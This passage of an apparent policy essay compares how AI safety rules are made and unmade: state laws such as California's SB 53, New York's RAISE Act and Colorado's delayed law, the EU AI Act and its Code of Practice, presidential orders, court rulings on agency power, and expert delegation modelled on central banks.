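Events in California fit the case for open contest better. In 2024 the legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 by large majorities. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused serious harm. OpenAI and several other companies opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

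Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener used its recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. SB 53 also singles out models by size, so Newsom did not insist on his stated objection. The main change was that developers' duties became lighter. They no longer had to hire an auditor or be able to shut a model down, and they got 15 days to report an incident.

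Because of the veto, supporters of regulation lost a year and several strong provisions. But the governor publicly explained the veto, and experts had time to examine the objections. The legislature could have tried to override the veto, but that would have required two-thirds of each chamber and would not have changed anyone's mind.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it the next year, a common practice in New York. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department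 of Financial Services.

This is a less flattering example of recorded compromise, because legislators debated and voted on the strong version in public, while the governor's staff negotiated the weaker one largely in private. The legislature voted again on the amendments only after the bargain was made. Anyone who checked only how her representative voted in June 2025 would have had a poor idea of the final law.

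Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of whether developers follow their own safeguards. The audits start in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the approach "reverse federalism," in which similar laws in enough states create a national standard before Congress acts.

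Similar state laws may also be harder to undo, because a developer that wants to end the reporting duty would have to persuade several state governments instead of one. But this gives the industry a stronger reason to seek a federal law, which could displace all of the state laws at once.

### Laws that changed before they took effect

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination and, in many cases, to assess a system's effects in advance. Governor Jared Polis signed it while expressing doubts, and urged the legislature to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

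The legislature could not agree on improvements, and in a special session in August 2025 it postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. The developer xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the law in court. Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026 (Broadband Breakfast), before any court had ruled, so the original law's main duties never applied to anyone. The replacement relies mainly on telling people when a company uses AI to make decisions about them.

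A law that has passed but not yet taken effect has few defenders, as with the parts of the Affordable Care Act that never took effect. Legislators also find it easier to postpone a law than to repeal it, because supporters can tell themselves that they have only given up some time. In Colorado, the delay gave opponents time to organise and led to a second round of bargaining in which supporters did worse.

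The European Union's AI Act had a longer start-up period and a better result. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, were still working on the text. Parliament added duties for these models. France, Germany and Italy resisted in late 2023, preferring that companies regulate themselves. The compromise that December set basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties, including reporting serious incidents, for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August.

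Different parts of the Act had different start dates. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments known as the Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many high-risk duties would have begun.

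| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
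| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The EU has many veto players. The Commission has to propose an amendment, and then a majority of Parliament and 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's people, have to approve it. These requirements did not prevent a delay, because almost everyone involved preferred delaying the rules to enforcing them without standards. This is consistent with Tsebelis's account.

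The Omnibus left the duties for frontier models unchanged, although governments had fought over them harder than over almost anything else in 2023. These duties were already in force when the Commission proposed it, and the large developers had spent money complying. They also apply to only a few rich companies, whereas the high-risk rules apply to many thousands of ordinary businesses, hospitals and public offices.

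Rules that took effect soon after enactment seem to have survived better than those with longer lead times. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. The EU's first bans began six months after the Act entered into force, and its duties for general-purpose models began after twelve. All of these rules remain in place. Colorado originally allowed more than 20 months, and the EU allowed 24 or 36 for high-risk systems, but legislators postponed all of those start dates. The longer lead times may not be the cause, because legislators allow more time for duties that are expensive and complicated, and companies would fight such duties whatever the start date.

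### Money and attention

Critics of making AI rules through legislatures argue that mainly people with money can influence the outcome. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports replacing state rules with light national ones. Its main target for the 2026 elections was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The fund planned to spend many millions on advertisements against him. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, which supports AI safety rules, so the dispute is still largely between groups with AI money.

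Such spending could influence legislators without changing any election result. A legislator who sees a colleague attacked for writing an AI bill may decide to write bills on other subjects. Because no record would show that decision, the effect of the money is very hard to measure, and spending plans alone cannot establish it.

Industry has also lost many public fights. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. Industry lost again when 99 senators voted against the moratorium. Companies seem to do better when fewer people are watching, such as when New York's governor bargained over penalties or when congressional staff decide whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling.

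Trying again after a defeat is also expensive. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, about 12 percent, according to CCIA's own count, reported by Broadband Breakfast. A national trade group can follow most of those bills and return each year to the ones that matter, while a parents' group in one state can perhaps follow two or three. Everyone has the same formal right to try again, but that right is worth more to an organisation with permanent staff.

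Lobbyists also supply information that legislators lack. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on his own assumptions about how much state laws slow companies down and how much AI raises productivity. Legislators need their own economists to judge how far off the estimate is.

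Voters are in a worse position. They can tell a candidate who wants more AI regulation from one who wants less, but few will read a 74-page bill to learn that its thresholds can only go up. Even people who follow the subject closely get details wrong, as the confusion over the three-year limit shows. Waldron's argument for legislatures can still hold, because it depends on citizens having equal votes, not on their being well informed. This is a bigger problem for Lafont's argument, because if citizens cannot follow what their representatives have agreed to, they come close to deferring blindly to politicians instead of to experts.

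Publishing a bill lets the public find mistakes in it. Anyone can read the FRONTIER Act, notice the gap for smaller developers and tell a journalist or a member of Congress before the vote. Outsiders cannot check a company's internal safety policy in this way until the company publishes it. Public scrutiny of bills depends on a small number of journalists, lawyers and campaigners having time to read them on everyone else's behalf.

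### How much the contest has settled

The deadline for reporting a serious incident has appeared in at least six American laws or bills.

| Law or bill | What happened to it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | In force since January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Utah's HB 286 (2026) | Died in the state senate | 15 days |
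| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Sponsors split it into separate bills | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Pending, with a rewrite under way | 72 hours |

All six texts, written by Republicans and Democrats in three states and in Congress, require developers to report incidents to a public authority. The disagreement is over a number that would be easy to change. OpenAI, which opposed the two California bills, now wants SB 53 to be stronger. By the definition above, whether developers should have to report serious incidents looks close to settled among the people who write and fight over these bills, although the White House opposed Utah's version outright.

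Open debate explains only part of this outcome. Repeated argument produced shared definitions, and legislators borrowed from one another's laws. But the duty also costs developers little, and they may have stopped resisting it because other proposals, such as shutdown orders and liability for harm, would cost them far more. The Hugging Face attack, which had nothing to do with legislative procedure, also changed minds.

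Which government should make the rules is far from settled. Congress has considered the question every year since 2025, and each side has had good reason to expect a better result later. Both also argue from principle. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored both House proposals, warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws would put the country behind China. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules before Congress chooses among them. A vote cannot end a dispute over who was entitled to vote as easily as it can end one over whether a deadline should be three days or fifteen.

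The few cases so far suggest that legislators are revising AI laws faster than most other laws. Berry, Burden and Howell's figure of 4 to 5 percent a year for federal programs implies that a new law has at most about a 10 percent chance of ending or changing substantially within two years. Of the four main laws discussed here that were enacted about a year ago or earlier, Colorado's and the EU's both changed substantially within about two years. New York's changed within months, though by prior agreement, and California's has not changed yet. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, and federal spending programs differ from regulation.

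Defenders of legislatures should welcome some of that revision, since late standards and faulty definitions need fixing. Colorado is more worrying because its legislature removed duties before anyone had tried them, and so learned very little about whether they would have worked. SB 53 has at least produced evidence about its own gaps, which California's legislators can use when they meet in 2027. Congress will be considering preemption at the same time. California could act on that evidence under a federal floor but not under a ceiling, so companies that say they want stronger reporting will have to decide which to lobby for.

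## Rules made by presidents and agencies

Two presidents made, changed and withdrew federal AI policy while Congress was still arguing over who should regulate frontier developers. A president can sign an executive order in an afternoon, and an agency can often write binding rules under a statute that Congress passed decades ago. The next president can revoke an order just as quickly, but undoing a regulation takes much more work.

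### Signing and revoking an order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal officials. White House staff usually draft it, Justice Department lawyers check that it is legal, and the president signs it. The power to give the instruction must come from a statute or the Constitution. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither gave him that power. A president who wants AI companies to report safety incidents therefore has to find a statute that lets an official demand the reports.

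Presidents can say that voters across the country chose them, which gives their orders some of what Scharpf calls input legitimacy. The process of issuing an order adds little legitimacy, because nobody has to hold a hearing, publish a draft or answer objections. A new president can revoke an order without giving a reason, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions, does not apply to presidents. Lowande and Poznansky found that most orders survive anyway. This is probably because later presidents don't object to them.

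### Writing and repealing a regulation

Suppose Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to require reports of serious AI incidents, but let its officials set the deadline and decide which incidents to include. Before requiring reports within 15 days, the officials would have to confirm that the statute authorized everything they wanted to require. This statutory basis connects the rule to an elected legislature, which is why a body with delegated power is easier to defend than a freestanding one. It also protects the rule in court if the statute is clear.

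The department would then publish a draft and invite comments. Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, explains that an agency must respond to significant comments, and courts have rejected replies that mention an objection without addressing it. Commenters can give their views but have no vote, and the number of comments means little. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7.7 million from one college student. The comment stage may do more for durability than for legitimacy, because an agency generally has to repeat it to repeal the rule, which often takes a year or more.

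The department would also have to explain its decision. In 1977 the Transportation Department required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, having found that airbags saved lives at a reasonable cost. A later administration dropped the requirement without considering whether to keep it for airbags alone, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled the repeal unlawful. An agency that changes a policy must acknowledge the change, show that the statute permits the new policy and give good reasons for it. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

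An explanation for changing a policy must also address the people who have come to rely on the old one. In 2020 the Court blocked the Trump administration's attempt to end a program that protected immigrants who had arrived as children from deportation, partly because officials had ignored how people relied on it. Patashnik expects people who have adapted to a rule to defend it politically, and this ruling also gives them some help in court.

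Court review gives opponents of an agency's rule another chance to contest it, before judges the agency does not control. This makes new rules less secure, but it can make existing rules more secure, because opponents of a repeal can challenge it too.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers of Congress can disapprove a new regulation by simple majority, and senators cannot block the vote by prolonging debate. If the president signs the resolution, the regulation ends, and the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. Presidents normally veto resolutions against their own agencies' rules, so the act matters mostly after the presidency changes party, when a new Congress can overturn rules that the previous administration finished in its last several months. Congress overturned only one rule under the act before 2017, then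 16 in 2017 and 2018.

These votes address the complaint that unelected officials write the rules. But members can only accept or reject a whole rule, and the ban on similar rules continues even if voters remove the majority that imposed it. If an agency finished an AI reporting rule in late 2028 and the other party then won the presidency and Congress, that party could quickly end the rule and make it hard to bring back.

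### How reversals fare in court

Davis Noll counted the outcomes of court challenges to the first Trump administration's agency actions. By January 2021, 278 cases had ended in a decision or in the agency backing down. The administration won 65 of them, or 23 percent, while earlier studies had found that agencies usually won about 70 percent. Excluding the cases in which the agency backed down, its win rate was still only 26 percent. The administration won more often before Republican-appointed judges, but still far less often than agencies usually do.

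Only 79 of the 278 cases involved an agency loosening regulation, so this is not quite a count of reversals. Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court*, published in October 2018, gives a narrower tally, in which the administration had won one challenge to a deregulatory rule and had lost or abandoned 18, a success rate of 5 percent. Davis Noll lists that article among those that used her running tally, so the two figures are not independent. Early cases may also have gone unusually badly because agencies rushed and skipped the comment stage.

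An agency that loses in court because it explained a policy poorly can write a better explanation and try again, but if the statute does not allow the policy, the agency has to give up or persuade Congress to change the law. The second kind of defeat was far more common in Davis Noll's data, so many of these defeats were probably lasting.

However, most major rules never face a court challenge, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity (2024), a research group at New York University, so a 23 percent success rate in court does not mean that three-quarters of attempts to remove regulations fail. The institute also found that presidents' success rates have generally been falling since the Clinton administration, so the decline began before Trump.

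His second administration has done somewhat better. The legal news service Law360 counted 83 wins and 150 losses by January 12, 2026, in cases about executive policies of all kinds, as Stern reports for the Association of American Universities. The administration won more often when it appealed, according to Law360's *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals*.

### Four readings of one statute

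Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for faster delivery. American rules on it have depended on how broadband is classified under the Communications Act. The act provides for heavy regulation of a "telecommunications service" and light regulation of an "information service", as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. Congress never clearly stated which of these broadband is, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could impose strict net neutrality rules only if broadband was a telecommunications service.

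| Year | Party with a majority on the FCC | How the FCC classified broadband | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Republican | Information service | The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2005 |
| 2015 | Democratic | Telecommunications service | An appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Republican | Information service | The same appeals court upheld most of it in 2019 |
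| 2024 | Democratic | Telecommunications service | Another appeals court suspended it, then struck it down in January 2025 |

The last three decisions all passed three to two along party lines. The 2015 rules lasted about three years. In 2018 the Senate voted under the Congressional Review Act to cancel their repeal, but the House never took up the resolution.

The same appeals court could uphold opposite rules because of the doctrine of *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. When a statute was ambiguous, judges had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it, even if they would have read it differently. The agency could later switch to another reasonable reading. Defenders can call this democratic, since voters who elected a new president got a new policy. But the doctrine also gave internet companies reason to treat each rule as temporary.

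In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly give an agency some discretion.

The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit suspended the FCC's restored net neutrality rules in August 2024, according to *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules* (Brown, Augustino and Mercer, 2025). It set the rules aside on January 2, 2025, holding that broadband is an information service. Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality* (2025) quotes the court as writing that it could now "end the FCC's vacillations". Law Dork's *Sixth Circuit strikes down net neutrality rule* notes that all three judges were Republican appointees.

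Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* explains that the judges did not consider themselves bound by the Supreme Court's 2005 decision about cable. *Loper Bright* had left earlier rulings on "specific agency actions" in place, but the judges treated the FCC's 2024 order as a different action from the 2002 order at issue in that decision.

The law firm Perkins Coie says any new federal rules would need clear authorization from Congress. The ruling has probably made the law more stable, but it did so by giving judges the choice that each new FCC majority used to make. Waldron would presumably object less to this than to a constitutional ruling, since Congress can override it with an ordinary statute, though in practice that statute would need 60 votes in the Senate.

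Perkins Coie adds that California's and Washington's own net neutrality laws still apply and influence what providers do nationwide. When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it also tried to bar states from passing their own. An appeals court upheld most of the repeal but struck down that ban, because the FCC could not give up its own power to regulate broadband and still forbid states from using theirs.

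### Clear authority for large decisions

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), two years before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court limited what agencies could do with vague statutes. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency had adopted a plan that would have pushed power companies to replace coal with gas, wind and solar energy. The Court held that Congress had not clearly given the agency the power to reshape the electricity industry in this way. Justice Neil Gorsuch summarised the rule in his concurring opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), writing that an agency that claims an "extraordinary" power must identify "clear" statutory authority for it.

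This rule matters a great deal for frontier AI because Congress has passed no statute setting safety duties for its developers, so agencies have to rely on older laws about trade, communications or industrial production. A court might well allow a modest duty, such as reporting incidents within 15 days, under a statute that lets an agency collect information from companies. The agency would find it much harder to justify a ban on training a model under the same statute. Scharpf's account of a government's moral authority leads to a similar distinction, though judges would base theirs on the wording of statutes.

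*West Virginia* ties major rules more closely to the elected legislature. But it may leave an agency unable to address a danger that Congress did not foresee, and a Congress that rarely agrees may not address it either. The decision also constrains a deregulating president who wants an agency to use an old statute to override state laws.

### Who can dismiss the regulators

Congress has often tried to limit the president's control over regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their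 service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's*.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses it must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. If some of that power belongs to officials the president cannot dismiss, he argued, voters no longer know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts also doubted that independence produces neutral experts, arguing that commissioners who are free of the president often just become more dependent on Congress.

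Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution also values stability and the impartial administration of the law, not only accountability to the president. Congress and many presidents had agreed that some decisions should depend on judgment and expertise as well as on who is in office. She argued that without protection from dismissal, other safeguards fail too. For example, a requirement that both parties have seats on a commission means little if the president can fire every member from one party. She feared that presidents could use agencies to punish their enemies and reward their allies.

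She also argued that presidents had always had some influence over commissioners, and pointed out that the FTC's priorities had changed from one administration to the next. This answers Roberts but weakens her own point about stability. The FCC was also supposed to be independent, but it reversed itself three times on broadband. On subjects that divide the parties, protection from dismissal seems to have done little to make rules last. The protection may have mattered more in individual cases, such as an investigation of a company whose owner is close to the president.

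Roberts's argument also has a gap, because voters choose a president on many issues at once and can hardly vote one out over an agency's decision about AI incidents. Nor can they deny another term to a president who is already in their final permitted term. Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about how much power it transfers to the president, who now has more control over agencies that write rules, enforce them and judge disputes. Gorsuch imagined a company that falls out of favor with the White House and faces one agency after another.

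Gorsuch also described delegation as a ratchet. Congress can delegate a power by simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it will veto a bill to take it back, so Congress needs enough votes to override the veto. The democratic case for delegation depends on the legislature being able to take the power back. If Congress gives an official power over frontier developers, it should expect presidents to control that power for a long time.

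The decision would change little about the FRONTIER Act, which already gives its main powers to Commerce Department officials who answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect commissioners from being fired without cause if they issue binding rules, judge cases or bring lawsuits. That would rule out an independent AI commission with ordinary enforcement powers. Congress might still be able to protect the members of a board that only investigates and reports on AI incidents, because the majority distinguished such work from law enforcement, but that board could not fine a developer that hid an incident.

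Congress could also require a certain number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, before a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that these rules could slow a commission or stop it from acting. The decision does not cover state agencies, so New York can still decide how to protect the officials who will enforce the RAISE Act.

### An exception for the central bank

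The Federal Reserve sets interest rates, and its governors have protection from removal similar to that which FTC commissioners had. The U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on the Fed's protection in *Slaughter* because the Fed may follow in the "distinct historical tradition" of two early national banks that presidents never fully controlled. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court blocked Trump from removing Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court voted five to four and upheld the governors' protection.

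According to the ABA Journal, Roberts said that any change to the Federal Reserve's independence "must come from Congress, not the courts". In *Slaughter*, he and five other justices had ended a similar arrangement that Congress had also created, so he needed history to explain the difference. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be treated this way. Economists have practical reasons for keeping electoral politics from influencing interest rates, but the Court relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States.

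That exception would be hard to extend to AI, since no early American institution did anything comparable. The Federal Reserve's own position is not completely secure either. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that the Court did not define what counts as sufficient cause to dismiss a governor.

### Biden's order and the chip rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies. It also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make those reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

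Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. The Republican platform had promised this during the campaign, so the revocation has a fair claim to input legitimacy. If the Commerce Department had finished its regulation, the new administration probably could not have removed it with a signature alone, though opponents could also have challenged in court whether a law on industrial production covered AI safety.

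Some of the order's content survived it. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use its figure of 10^26, and Biden's administration set up the office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An order can have lasting effects if legislators copy its ideas or officials build an institution that later presidents find useful.

The "diffusion" rule on exports of advanced AI chips had a shorter life, although it was a regulation. The Commerce Department issued it a week before Biden left office. It divided the world into three groups:

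- Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy.
- China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely cut off.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the department announced it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

The usual procedures gave the diffusion rule little protection, because Congress exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Officials could issue the rule without first taking comments, and their successors could abandon it just as quickly. Its main duties never applied to anyone, as with Colorado's original AI law. The rule was issued in the administration's last week, so it had little time to gain supporters, and Nvidia, which sells most of the chips it covered, had opposed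 it from the start.

### An order against state laws

In December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order against them. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. It also asked the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and told the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state AI laws.

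The order could not repeal any state law. The Justice Department challenged Colorado's law, but SB 53's reporting duty was still in force nearly a year later. The two commissions are also in a weak position to override that duty. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether statutes on communications and deceptive business practices cover the matter. Under *West Virginia*, they might also ask whether Congress had clearly given the FCC power over AI models. The FCC's failure to stop state net neutrality laws is a discouraging precedent.

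*Slaughter* makes it easier for the president to get the commissions to try, since commissioners who refuse risk losing their jobs. The president now has more control over the regulators, while the courts give those regulators less freedom to interpret their statutes. Rules may now change more sharply with each president where Congress has given an agency clear discretion, but a court may settle what a vague statute means before the next election.

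### The White House Accord

By 2026 the administration was moving towards some oversight of frontier models through voluntary agreements. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On September 29 he and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

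The six executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Each signatory's company is supposed to:

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from breaking into other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
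- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for overseeing all this.

Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The companies agreed to develop common standards, which might later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord currently provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board. The accord's four commitments don't include reporting incidents to a public authority, which SB 53 requires.

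If a company falsely told the public that it was keeping these commitments, the FTC could perhaps sue it for deception. After *Slaughter*, the president who arranged the accord could dismiss commissioners who brought or refused to bring such a case.

The follow-up to the accord has been mostly plans. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Congress had not put the accord's terms into law by the start of December. OpenAI signed the accord, but California still sued it seven weeks later over the Hugging Face attack.

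## Rules made by expert bodies, standard setters and private verifiers

Federal AI policy has changed with each recent president, so some people who want steadier rules propose delegating the work to specialists who stay on after elections. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone made the best-known case for such delegation in the 1990s. He argued that politicians lack the time and knowledge to settle technical details, and that they cannot make believable promises about policy after the next election because the winners may want something else.

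The two reasons for delegating call for different arrangements. If a legislature wants knowledge, it should supervise the experts so that they serve its goals. If it wants a believable promise, it has to let the experts refuse instructions, because otherwise their promise is no more believable than a politician's. Majone also limited his argument to policies that can benefit nearly everyone. He thought elected bodies should decide who gains at whose expense.

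### Central banks

Monetary policy is the most studied case of such a promise. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon later gave it a simple form. Suppose a government wants to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = π² + λ(k − (π − πᵉ))²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on their wages, k is how far the government wants to push output above its normal level, and λ is how much it cares about doing so. Unexpected inflation raises output for a while, so the government is tempted to create some. But people know this and expect the inflation. The only rate that the government will choose and people will correctly expect is π = λk. If k is 4 and λ is 1.5, inflation is 6 percent and output is no higher than normal.

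Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 solution was to appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. With a λ of 0.5, inflation falls to 2 percent and average output stays the same. But such a banker does too little in a recession.

In an early study, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared central bank independence and economic performance in 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and averaged about 3 percent inflation, while Spain and New Zealand had the least independent and averaged about 8 percent. Countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

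Adam Posen objected that central bank independence and low inflation may share a cause. Where banks and other financial firms are powerful and oppose inflation, they can win both. German voters also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have punished any government that let prices rise. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for factors such as public debt and openness to trade. In 2010 Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan reviewed 59 studies and found that the published results exaggerated the effect of independence, but that some effect remained after they corrected for this.

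In May 1997, a new British government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Within weeks, bond prices implied that investors expected long-run inflation to be about half a percentage point lower. The country's voters and financial firms had hardly changed in that time, which makes this result harder to explain away. The evidence comes from one country and measures what investors believed, but that belief is relevant because the theory is about whether promises are believable.

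### How much of this applies to AI

The British government still sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses how to meet it. A legislature could divide work on AI similarly by defining the harm to prevent and letting experts choose the tests. The Europeans in Bertsou's experiment also liked experts best as drafters and supervisors.

The difficulty is writing the target. Statisticians publish an inflation rate every month, so anyone can see whether the central bank has missed its target, but AI policy has no equivalent measure. People want AI policy to prevent catastrophes, protect jobs, copyright and national security, and let medical research speed up, and they disagree about how to trade these goals off. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the committee may have done well, been lucky or guarded against a danger that did not exist. A target based on the number of reported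 incidents would be worse than useless, because a committee could improve its score by making reports harder to file.

Majone's first reason applies well to AI, since specialists know more about testing models. His second applies only in part. A government may promise to block dangerous models, then allow one when a company has spent billions on it and a foreign rival is about to release its own. Developers who expect this will prepare less carefully, and an independent body might be more likely to keep the promise. But many changes in AI policy are not broken promises. Trump and Biden wanted different policies, and Trump's voters had reason to expect a change. Protecting AI policy from such a change would mean protecting one side's view of who should bear the risks, which falls outside the limits Majone set.

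An expert body with the independence of a central bank would also face a legal obstacle in the United States, because Congress can probably no longer protect the heads of enforcement agencies from dismissal. Narrow tasks on which most people agree, such as deciding what a useful incident report contains, suit such a body best, but they are also the tasks for which a legislature least needs to give up control.

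### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has gone furthest in asking experts to fill in the details of an AI law. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that these duties were left underspecified because they were added to the Act late.

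In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write a code of practice that would fill in such details. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The Code was due in May 2025. The experts delivered it on July 10, three weeks before the duties began (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in the Code's chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (EPRS, 2025).

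The safety chapter replaces "undue delay" with four deadlines for a first report. A developer has two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. American legislators have alternated between 72 hours and 15 days as a single deadline for all incidents. Varying the deadline with the harm is a sensible refinement of the kind one hopes experts will make.

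The Code is voluntary. The Commission and a board of national representatives have judged it adequate, so a company that signs can more easily show that it complies with the Act, by following the Code. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show by other means that it meets them. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, however, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

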